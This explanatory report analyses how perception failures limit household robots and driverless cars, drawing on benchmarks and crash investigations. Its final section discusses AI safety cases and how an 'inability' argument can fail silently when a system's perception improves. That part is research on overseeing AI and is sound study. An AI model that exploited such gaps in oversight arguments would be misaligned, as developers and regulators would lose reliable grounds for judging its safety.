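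Some of the difficulty comes from memory and from chaining movements together. Robot Learning Collective's *winning behavior 1k challenge*, the winners' account of their entry, explains that many moments in a task look alike, so a robot that does not track its progress may choose the wrong action. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026) cites a finding that completing one skill does not always leave the robot ready for the next. Agents with idealised movement rarely have this problem.

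Scores have since risen, but on a different set of tasks. *What Actually Matters?* (Hammele, Huber and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 39% on the public test set of the 100-task version, using a model based on the 2025 winner. The 2025 competition also had a track that let robots query the simulator for anything, including exact object positions. Stanford's 2026 competition has a single track, in which robots get colour images, depth and a sense of their own joints, so its rankings will not measure how much perfect perception would add.

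## Physical robots in homes and kitchens

Unlike most agents in simulated homes, a real robot has to judge exactly where an object is, move its arm there and grip the object firmly enough to hold it without breaking it.

Real kitchens make each of these steps difficult. Objects hide one another, and a camera can't see the back of anything. Depth cameras often misjudge glass and clear plastic because light passes through them. A towel has no fixed shape, so the robot has to find its corners each time. When the gripper closes, it often blocks the camera's view of the point of contact. Whether the object slips depends on friction, weight and force, which an image shows only indirectly.

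The robot also has to keep looking while it moves, because its own arm may push the object aside. Tech Times' *Figure AI's Helix-02 Robots Complete Full 8-Hour Autonomous Shifts* (2026) describes how Figure, a Californian company, splits this work between two models in its humanoid robots. A vision-language model interprets the scene seven to nine times a second, while a faster model sends commands to the robot's joints 200 times a second.

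### Recognising an object and locating it

To grasp a cup, a robot must recognise it and also estimate its pose (its position and orientation) accurately enough for the fingers to close around it.

*OK-Robot* (Liu, Orru and colleagues, 2024) used separate models for recognising objects and for grasping them. The robot has wheels, one arm and a two-fingered gripper. A person first scans the room with an iPhone. Image-recognition models find the objects in the scan, and the software stores them in a three-dimensional map of 5 cm cubes. When someone asks for an object, the software picks the cube whose stored description best matches the words, and the robot drives to within arm's length.

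A 5 cm map is accurate enough for driving but too coarse for grasping, so the robot takes a new colour and depth image. A grasping model then proposes gripper positions, and another model outlines the requested object so that the software can discard grasps on anything else. The software ranks the remaining grasps by S − θ⁴/10, where S is the grasping model's score and θ is the angle between the grasp normal and the floor normal. This ranking favours flat, horizontal grasps, which still work when the camera and arm are slightly misaligned.

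### Where OK-Robot failed

Liu and colleagues ran 171 trials in ten homes new to the robot. In each trial, it had to pick up an object and put it somewhere else. They then tidied each room twice, removing clutter, moving objects to accessible places and excluding ambiguous ones.

| State of the room | Failed to find or reach the object | Failed to pick it up | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| As found | 15% | 25% | 58.5% |
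| Tidied once | 12% | 16% | Not given |
| Tidied twice | 4% | 13% | 82.4% |

Failures in putting the object down make up the small remainder. Across all three rounds, the most common specific cause was retrieving the wrong object from the map (9.3%), followed by an unsuitable grasp pose (8.0%) and hardware problems (7.5%). Many rarer causes account for the rest.

The robot retrieved the wrong object partly because of how requests were worded. It failed to find a "grey eye glass box" but found the same object when asked for a "grey eyeglass box". Its map had not changed, so a sharper camera might not have helped. Liu and colleagues suggest that the robot should ask the user to confirm its choice.

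Failed grasps had a wider mix of causes. Transparent objects left gaps in the depth data, which is a perception problem. Slight misalignment between the camera and arm could cause grasps of small objects to fail. Books and chocolate bars lay too flat for two fingers to lift. Sometimes the chosen grasp was good, but the arm hit something because it always followed the same approach path. The arm also couldn't lift more than 1 kg or reach the middle of a bed, and better vision would not change those limits.

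If the robot had always found and reached the right object, but failed at later steps at the same rate as before, its success rate in untidied rooms would have risen from 58.5% to about 69%, closing a quarter of the gap to 100%. Better vision alone would probably have helped less, because some failures to find or reach the object came from badly worded requests or from places where the robot could not get close enough.

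The same robot scored 24 points higher in tidied rooms. Some of that gain came from easier tasks, since the researchers also excluded objects that were too large, translucent or slippery.

### A robot without an arm

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on robot tasks that don't require grasping. It comes from Andon Labs, which tests AI models in practical jobs. The models control a small wheeled robot with a camera, a laser scanner and a tray by choosing actions such as turning, taking a photo, sending a message or driving to a point on the map.

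Each model had five attempts at each of six tasks, all related to delivering butter. Three people also operated the robot through the same tools, without knowing the tasks or the layout in advance. The table shows four of the six models.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages near the exit | 100% | 100% | 60% | 20% | 100% |
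| Work out which package holds butter | 40% | 0% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the user has moved | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the user confirms the pickup | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Complete the whole delivery | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | 37% | 30% | 23% | 95% |

People scored 95%, which shows that the robot's camera and map provide enough information for the job. But people are better than the models at both reading images and planning, so the result doesn't show which of these causes the models to fail.

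The recorded runs help to separate perception errors from movement errors. In the package task, Claude Opus 4.1 correctly described three containers and tried to look more closely at the paper bag that held the butter. It turned too far, tried to turn back, lost its bearings and gave up. GPT-5 drove 20 cm forward, read the sticker about chilling perishables and gave the right answer. Claude's score of zero on this visual inference task was therefore at least partly due to poor control of the robot's position.

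Several other failures have little to do with sight. Grok 4 returned to its charger six seconds after announcing a delivery, before the user could reply. When planning routes, the models repeatedly chose points on a straight line to the target and ignored the walls shown on the map. Sharrock and colleagues attribute Claude's 60% on that task to luck, because failed moves happened to carry the robot around a corner.

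They conclude that no single bottleneck explains the results. They list image understanding as a main weakness for only one of the six models, GPT-5. This fits poorly with GPT-5's second-best score on the package task, which depends heavily on reading an image. But with five attempts per task, one run changes a score by 20 points.

Perception and control errors can also combine. Models often failed to tell stairs from ramps. In one case, a model drove a robot closer to some stairs to photograph them and warn people about them, but it steered imprecisely and the robot went over the edge.

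### Newer models with arms and hands

Models have since become much better at moving around, at least in simulation. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a test that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis released in November 2026. Nine language models write code to direct a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. A separate controller keeps the robot balanced. Each model gets five practice runs per task and is then tested in scenes with a different layout and lighting.

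All nine models earned full marks for moving through a warehouse, so the changes did not stop them from navigating. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 71.0 out of 100 overall, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 at 57.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 46.2. But no model put any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 dishwasher trials they placed only five dishes in the rack. Whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot had pressed the box between its palms without using its fingers.

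Holding a box between the palms requires much less accuracy than closing the fingers around it. The models may have misjudged where the objects were, or they may have located them correctly but failed to control the fingers. The scores fit both explanations. They also don't show how much the new lighting and layout reduced performance, because they include no results from unchanged scenes.

Other evidence suggests that general-purpose models are better at understanding a scene than at precise movement. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* examines GPT-6 Astra's results on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks. Astra did very well on tasks that need general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, but struggled with precise ones, such as inserting tubes into a rack. The best specialised robot models moved more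 precisely but could not handle changes in what the objects or instructions meant. Astra briefly ranked first because many of the tasks reward this kind of understanding, and a few more precision tasks could have changed the order.

Models still have trouble judging where things are. The best model that Gupta and colleagues tested correctly answered 52.5% of the 200 robotics questions in AgentVQA, which the researchers deliberately chose to be hard. They classified 65% of the errors they examined from Gemini 3.1 Pro as spatial confusion, meaning mistakes about how things are arranged, though Gemini itself sorted the errors before people checked a sample. Still, the results suggest that a model can recognize every object without knowing its position well enough to act.

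### The same model with better controls

Some failures disappear when engineers change only the software between the model and the robot. Laurente-Ticong reports an experiment by the non-profit RoboCurve in which GPT-6 Astra used real robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in five of ten attempts. With new tools that let it adjust the speed and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all ten. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and the average cost fell from $164 to $13.

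Ten attempts per version is a small sample, but chance would produce a difference this large only about 3% of the time. The model's vision was the same in both versions, so either the original failures did not come from misreading the scene, or faster controls gave the model enough chances to correct its mistakes.

Other results from RoboCurve vary greatly with the task. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* reports that Astra used two arms to put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, while Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in eight. On a harder task, Astra succeeded in two of 20 attempts.

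The same article describes HomeBody, a system from Stanford and Caltech in which Astra controls a real Unitree G1. The robot explored a kitchen it had never seen, and the system built a digital copy of the room that kept track of objects after they went out of view. The robot then collected coffee bags and threw away spoiled milk. In another task, it searched its stored images for a person's medication, opened the right drawer and handed over the tablets.

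HomeBody's robot sometimes misses an object when it closes its hand, then tries another grip or moves to a new position. It also stands still while waiting for Astra's output, and its finger motors overheat during long use. The team has shown only two tasks in one laboratory kitchen, so HomeBody has no meaningful success rate yet. Its retries do show that a robot can sometimes complete a task even when its first estimate of an object's position is wrong.

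### What the training data leaves out

A robot has to be taught how to recover from a missed grasp. The 2025 BEHAVIOR competition for simulated household robots provided 200 demonstrations for each of 50 tasks, about 1,200 hours in all. The winning team, Robot Learning Collective, points out that every demonstration was a success and none showed a recovery. If a robot trained on this data knocks over a cup, it is in a situation that its training never covered.

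Stanford's *Challenge Leaderboard* ranks entries by q-score, the fraction of a task's goals that the robot achieves. The winner scored 26% but fully completed only 12.4% of its runs. The next two teams fully completed 11.4% and 10.8%, even though they had object outlines from the simulator.

The two leading teams both started from π0.5, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, and addressed the missing recoveries. Larchenko and colleagues added correction rules written for the competition, including one for the gripper. The runner-up, *Openpi Comet* (2025), also trained on its own robot's successful runs.

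General-purpose models can now compete with these specialised systems on some of the tasks. *RoboHarness* (2026) uses a Qwen model with human-written instructions for each task. It scored 0.87 for picking up trash, compared with the competition winner's 0.67, but 0.40 for turning on a radio, where the winner scored 0.60. With five runs per task, a single run could account for the difference on the radio task.

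### Unfamiliar homes

Some of the best recent results come from the companies that make the robots. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that Figure tested its Helix 2.5 system in 30 homes where the robots had not trained. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. They succeeded in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version without Figure's large dataset of human behaviour.

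Figure says it kept the task-specific training and other conditions the same, so the 47-point gain should come from the additional data. The completion rates show that a lack of training data caused a large part of the weaker version's failures, but not whether the additional data taught the robots to recognise unfamiliar rooms, to move better or both.

Sunday Robotics reports a much higher success rate for a single chore. Its wheeled robot, Memo, folded laundry successfully 99.1% of the time in homes it had never entered, according to News Anyway's *Sunday Robotics Home Robot Folds Clothes in Unfamiliar Houses with 99.1% Success* (2026). The items ranged from baby clothes to 8XL shirts. Memo first learns from people wearing gloves with sensors that match those in its hands, and a fleet of robots then practises and learns from its mistakes.

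Nobody outside the two companies has confirmed these figures. Even if they are accurate, the difference between 56% and 99.1% doesn't mean Memo is the better robot, because Figure included tidying and making beds. Sunday says Memo cannot yet vacuum, organise toys, fasten zips or make coffee reliably.

### The argument over touch

In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that robots trained on video will not learn to use their hands well. At the time, Figure and Tesla both planned to train humanoids mainly on video of people doing everyday tasks.

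Brooks argues that before machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text, engineers already knew how to capture the information that matters in each. Speech systems, for example, build on decades of work on sending intelligible voices over telephone lines. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch. If dexterity depends on touch, video lacks essential information, and adding more video will not supply it.

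Brooks argues that dexterity depends on touch. He notes that the hairless skin of the human hand has about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Some of them detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. He also cites a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbs her fingertips, she drops and fumbles the matches and takes about four times as long.

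The demonstration supports a weaker claim than the one Brooks needs. The woman still lit the match, so fingertip touch made her faster and more reliable but was not essential. She could also still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles, while a robot trained only on video might lack both senses. Robots also don't have to work the way people do. In the Artificial Analysis test, the simulated humanoid moved boxes without using its fingers.

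Folding laundry is a poor test of the disagreement. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who explains that folding towels and T-shirts requires little force, a simple pinch and a precision of only 1 to 3 cm. The robot can also see whether its grip is good. Brooks would therefore expect a high success rate at folding even without touch. Memo doesn't show that video is enough either, because the gloves used to train it record more than video.

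Figure's package-sorting demonstration supports the developers more strongly. In May 2026, its robots sorted packages for eight hours at about three seconds per package, roughly the speed of a person. Tech Times reports that they worked "purely from camera pixels". They had to find the barcode, pick up the package and put it down with the barcode facing the conveyor. By Figure's account, vision is enough for repeated handling of small packages, but the demonstration provides little evidence about whether it is enough for matches, buttons or zips.

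A poor sense of touch doesn't clearly explain which chores robots still do badly, either. Fastening a zip probably requires a good sense of touch, as Brooks would predict. Vacuuming and organising toys need much less, yet Memo is not reliable at them. In a separate experiment by Artificial Analysis, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once after a warning that it was fragile. They may have gripped it too hard, which a sense of touch could prevent, or dropped it or knocked it against something.

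Brooks also predicts that profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. Market Business News cites a BMW pilot in which a Figure robot moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours. The pilot shows that a humanoid can do useful factory work, but it doesn't show that the work is profitable or that the robot can handle varied objects. Both sides have a commercial interest in the answer, including Brooks, whose company makes wheeled warehouse robots.

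A direct test would train the same robot on the same tasks with and without touch data. None of these results comes from such a test, but the equipment for one is starting to appear. Brooks describes an MIT device that fixes a robot hand to a person's glove and records what its touch sensors detect while the person moves it.

### What better vision would add

OK-Robot succeeds 58.5% of the time, and perfect vision would probably eliminate between a quarter and a half of its failures. The lower figure assumes that perfect vision would only help the robot find objects. It would also prevent some bad grasps, although Liu and colleagues don't report how many of these came from misjudging an object's position or shape. If a third of them did, perfect vision would raise the success rate to about 78%, eliminating nearly half of the failures. Preventing some of the others would require a different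 gripper, a stronger arm or a better-planned path.

Recognition errors probably cause a smaller share of failures in the newest systems, which use much stronger models than OK-Robot did and do well when a task mainly requires understanding a scene. Misjudging an object's exact position may still cause many failed grasps. HomeRobot's better agent still failed 85% of its tasks in a simulated home when given perfect object masks, so a robot might be far from reliable even if it recognised and located objects perfectly.

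Training data and control software have produced the largest measured gains, at 47 points in Figure's trials and five of ten attempts in RoboCurve's. These gains can't be added to the estimate for vision, because they come from different robots and tasks and more data can also improve a robot's vision. Hardware trouble caused 7.5% of OK-Robot's trials to fail, so more reliable hardware would have raised its success rate by at most about that many points. The contribution of touch is unknown, but it is probably small for towels and packages and could be large for small or fragile objects that the hand hides from the camera. If poor touch sensing is the main obstacle with those objects, the failures would still be failures of perception, but better cameras would not fix them.

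## Driverless cars

Developers have probably spent more time and money on perception for driverless cars than for any other kind of robot. A car also doesn't have to handle objects. Once it has detected what is around it and predicted what will happen next, it only has to steer, accelerate and brake. Driverless cars are therefore a good case for studying what still goes wrong when a machine perceives its surroundings well.

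The software turns sensor data into movement in stages. Cameras, radar and often lidar, which measures distance with laser light, collect the data. Detection finds that something is there, and classification decides what it is. Tracking links detections over time, which gives the object's speed and heading. Prediction estimates where the object will go, and planning chooses the car's own path and speed. A mistake in an early stage can carry through to all the later ones.

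### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the federal National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, uses the car's data to reconstruct how the software interpreted her.

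| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
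| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, with a collision imminent |

The changing labels mattered because the software discarded an object's tracking history whenever its classification changed. Herzberg had been walking across the road for several seconds, but after each change the software treated her as a newly detected object. The label also determined the path the software predicted for her. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane and that an unknown object would stay put. It could have used her measured speed to predict that she would cross, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. The investigators add that the design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

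Uber's braking rules then delayed the car's response. The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding Herzberg would have required harder braking than Uber allowed. It waited one second before braking, to verify the hazard and give the operator time to act, but did not alert the operator. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might make the car brake violently for no reason. After that second, the software still could not prevent the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of a crash. It sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

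This was a failure of perception, even though the radar detected her when the car was about 110 metres away. Uber capped the car's braking at 7 m/s² and the rate at which braking could increase at 5 m/s³. Under those limits, a car travelling at nearly 45 mph needs about 42 metres to stop, 26 while the braking builds up and 16 at the maximum. The Uber car was still about 50 metres away when its software first labelled her a bicycle from the lidar data. If the software had predicted at that moment that the bicycle would cross the car's path, the car could have stopped in time even though the label was wrong.

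A simulation of the car's factory-fitted automatic braking system supports this reading. Uber switched that system off whenever its own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars might have interfered with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. The braking system recognised her as a hazard only at 50 metres, less than half the distance at which Uber's radar had detected her. Even so, it avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfectly working sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

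Herzberg might have survived if the software had classified her correctly and consistently, or if its tracker had kept its history when her label changed. A failure analysis would probably attribute the crash to perception because that error came first, even though the second change leaves perception as it was. After the crash, Uber made the second change and also allowed the car to brake hard when a collision was unavoidable. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that the new software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before impact, but its engineers had already studied this crash in detail.

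The safety board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. She was looking down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, and the board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and failing to guard against inattention.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

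On 2 October 2023, a human driver struck a woman in San Francisco and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, which was owned by General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then moved again and dragged her about six metres (20 feet). She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that, according to Exponent, the car had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other vehicle. The software then made the critical mistake of classifying the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over.

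Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors from the same analysis. The car failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. These findings are compatible if the car tracked her correctly until about the moment of impact and then lost track of her.

Pulling over is a reasonable response to a glancing blow from another vehicle, because a car that stays in its lane may cause a second crash. The car's action was therefore appropriate for the collision it had wrongly detected. This was a perception failure in the broad sense, since the car's model of its surroundings was wrong. But a sharper view of the road ahead might not have helped, because outward-facing cameras can't see a person under the car.

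Better state tracking could have helped, because a person who is directly in front of a car before a collision and nowhere to be seen afterwards may well be underneath it. A stricter rule would also have prevented the dragging, such as requiring a car to stay still after any possible contact with a pedestrian until a person has checked. But more cars would then block traffic after false alarms. Uber faced a similar tradeoff when it decided to delay emergency braking.

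### Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. The system relies entirely on cameras. Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021 and introduced software meant to detect when the cameras have poor visibility.

The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 it had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes crashes in which FSD did not recognise common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. In the additional crashes found during the review, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead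 or never detected it.

Here the car failed to detect the vehicle in front, and it also failed to detect that its cameras had stopped working well. The regulator is concentrating on the second failure because the driver is the backup, and a driver who gets an early warning can deal with a hazard that the cameras miss.

Tesla's own analysis suggests that an update to the warning software might have affected three of the nine crashes. The company has claimed that a new way of processing camera data, "direct photon counting", eliminates the loss of vision in glare. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, asks which cars have it and requests all tests of it in reduced visibility. NHTSA also asks how far the system can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare, and requests everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us".

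The title alone doesn't show that radar would have prevented any of these crashes. But the letter also requests comparisons between versions and configurations of the system. If Tesla has compared how camera-only cars and cars that also had radar performed in the same bad weather, the results would be the best available measure of how much improved sensing would help.

Calculating a crash rate from the nine crashes would require knowing how far the cars drove in such conditions with the system on. NHTSA has asked for mileage by month, and it suspects that gaps in Tesla's data have led to under-reporting. The investigation advanced to an engineering analysis in March 2026. NHTSA (2026) estimates that the analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles, though some may not have an active subscription.

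The analysis was still open in October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, and NHTSA had not announced a finding. That month a Tesla drove into a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car. The driver said he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active, and nobody has established that poor visibility played a part.

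### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. US law generally requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them.

According to Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some of its cars passed stopped school buses because of a fault in prediction and planning. Waymo had designed its cars not to block priority vehicles, which include school buses. This caused no trouble near stopped buses until an August 2025 software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. The software then sometimes classified a car waiting for a bus as blocking it, and the car moved on. In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph and passed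 a bus whose stop arm was still out.

By this account, the cars detected the bus, identified it as a school bus and began to respond correctly. More accurate sensors would not have fixed the fault. Waymo fixed it by giving staying stopped for a school bus priority over keeping out of the way. The update reached all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

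The violations continued, and at least one had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on while the stop arms were still out.

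Perception played some part in this failure. The day was clear, the red lights were flashing and the bus had two stop arms extended, yet the software's confidence was too low for it to decide without a human. Deferring to the human was still appropriate, and the car would have stayed where it was if the human had answered correctly. Five ordinary passenger cars also passed the bus during the stop.

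On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the 2025 fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator has identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. It also reports that the Austin school district documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta documented six. The regulator keeps the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing.

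Violations continued after the update, but it may still have made them less frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while the period since the fix includes most of one school year and the start of another, so most incidents could have come after the update even if it had halved the weekly rate. In a statement carried by The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo says that it has received no citations since March. Those months include the summer holiday, and a citation requires someone to record the violation.

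### Other failures with good sensors

Several of Waymo's other problems also involve how the car used the information it had. In January 2026, one of its cars struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for a place with young pedestrians at drop-off time. Waymo, quoted by Education Week (2026), cites how much the car slowed before impact as evidence of its safety benefit.

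A car's cameras and lidar cannot detect a child hidden behind another vehicle until she steps out. The car can only allow for that possibility by driving more slowly near schools, which is a matter of planning. How slowly it should drive depends partly on how much risk is acceptable, which sensors cannot determine.

HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child Raises*, an article from a news aggregator, describes three more kinds of failure:

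- In April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio identified water on the road as possibly too deep. It slowed down but drove in anyway.
- In spring 2026, Waymo cars entered closed construction zones at least 13 times in five weeks. One car in Phoenix ignored a sign announcing that a ramp was closed.
- In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights, and Waymo cars stalled in front of them. Staff had to retrieve at least 63 vehicles by hand, and one emergency vehicle lost 40 minutes.

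The flooded road is the clearest case of a car that perceived a hazard and responded badly. The construction zones are harder to classify, because a car that ignores a sign may have missed it, misread it or given it too little weight. During the power cut, the cars were too cautious or had no suitable procedure for so many dark traffic lights at once.

These cases show that a car with lidar, radar and cameras can still fail in ways that look careless to a human driver. They don't show that perception causes few failures in driverless cars overall, because people notice when a car stops for a bus and then passes it, while a brief perception error with no consequences leaves no public record.

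### Safety and deployment figures

Waymo reports far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* cites the company's claims of 80% fewer crashes with injuries, 91% fewer with serious injuries and 92% fewer involving pedestrians. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo's safety chief cites 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, which is the same reduction of about 92%. By November 2026, HeadTopics was quoting a 95% reduction for serious injuries.

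All these figures come from Waymo and compare its cars with human drivers. The comparison is fair only if the human drivers used similar streets at similar times, because a taxi confined to certain urban areas faces different dangers from the average American car. Still, a gap this wide would be hard to explain by choice of streets alone. Crash rates also leave out much of the behaviour described above, such as passing a school bus or blocking an ambulance without hitting anyone.

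Tesla's system cannot be compared with human drivers in the same way, because a person supervises it and so its crash rate reflects both the software and the driver.

Waymo's cars had covered 100 million driverless miles by July 2025 and were adding about two million a week that autumn, according to NHTSA. Recall filings give a rough idea of how the fleet grew. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (May 2025) covers 1,212 vehicles with software from before November 2024, and the school bus recall, for software released a year later, covers 3,067. Claims Journal cites reports that Waymo plans to expand its fleet fivefold to 20,000, which implies about 4,000 cars in late 2026.

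### How driverless service spread

Driverless service has spread one area at a time, not across the whole country after a single advance in perception. In 2018, Uber's test cars could drive themselves only on routes that the company had already mapped by hand. Uber also limited them to 45 mph and kept them off highways and out of heavy rain and snow. Waymo's cars are far more capable, but they too operate only within defined areas and conditions.

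Rare events are one reason driverless cars still fail. Uber's fleet had driven the loop where Elaine Herzberg died about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles, before one of its cars encountered her pushing a bicycle across the road and fatally struck her. Waymo said in January 2026 that its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week. If there were 2,000 a week, cars that behaved correctly 99.9% of the time would still break the law about twice a week. A new city brings its own rare events, such as the flooded roads in San Antonio.

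It also takes a long time to prove that a car is safe. Suppose a company wants to show that its cars cause a certain kind of serious accident no more than once in 100 million miles. To be 95% confident, it would need to drive about 300 million miles without one, which would take nearly three years at two million miles a week. Software changes weaken the evidence collected so far. The fault that caused the school bus violations was introduced by an update, after the fleet had already driven tens of millions of miles.

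Cruise's whole driverless service stopped within weeks because its car misread the San Francisco collision and the company was not open about it. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the collision, partly because, as Cruise acknowledges, the state accused it of failing to disclose that the car had dragged the woman. Company leaders and more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, according to Luu, who published notes on the law firm's review. Many of Cruise's leaders lost their jobs, and the company cut 24% of its workforce (Koopman, 2024).

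Waymo has kept expanding during several investigations. Its school bus recall took no cars off the road, and the company rejected a request to stop operating near schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Without detailed federal rules, some states have written their own, which is another reason for service to spread one place at a time.

There is less evidence about cost. A new area may need maps, test drives, remote assistants and crews to recover stranded cars, and better sensors don't remove the need for any of these. Better perception might reduce some of the costs, for example if cars needed help less often.

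Tesla's system has spread much further than Waymo's, although it has fewer kinds of sensors and is under investigation by NHTSA for perception failures. That investigation covers about a thousand times as many vehicles as the agency's query into Waymo's system. Tesla could sell its system so widely because a human driver remains responsible for catching its mistakes. A company that removes the driver has to deal with those mistakes itself, so it has reason to expand only as fast as it can show that they are rare.

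In areas that driverless cars already serve, a software update can change their behaviour within weeks. Waymo's faulty prediction software was in wide use within a few weeks of its release, and the correction reached every affected car in 12 days. An improvement in perception could spread through an existing fleet just as quickly, even if the number of cities grew slowly.

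## Safety margins that rest on weak perception

Better perception usually makes a car safer, but it would make some other systems more dangerous, because poor perception is all that keeps them from doing a particular kind of harm. For example, a program that could otherwise open thousands of false accounts may get stuck at a picture puzzle on the first page. This protection is a perception-linked safety margin, and a developer who improves the system's perception can remove it without noticing.

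### The inability argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and AI researchers have since borrowed it. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes four kinds of argument an AI developer could make: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe (inability), that the developer's restrictions would stop it from causing one (control), that it reliably would not cause one even if it could (trustworthiness), or that a credible AI adviser vouches for its safety (deference).

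To argue inability, a developer first has a red team look for ways that users or the system itself could cause the harm. The team designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out the real plan. The developer must then show that the system fails these tasks even after training on them, and that it will keep failing them however it learns or changes during use. *Safety Cases* rates these tests as practical and potentially strong evidence, but of little use for much more capable systems. The sample safety case in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), written with the systems of that time in mind, argues from inability.

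A failed proxy task doesn't show why the system failed. A model may give useless advice about an experiment because it lacks the knowledge or because it can't read the photograph, and the score may be the same. But the reason determines which later change would make a safety argument based on the failure false. If the model knows the biology and only misreads the photograph, better vision alone would make the argument false.

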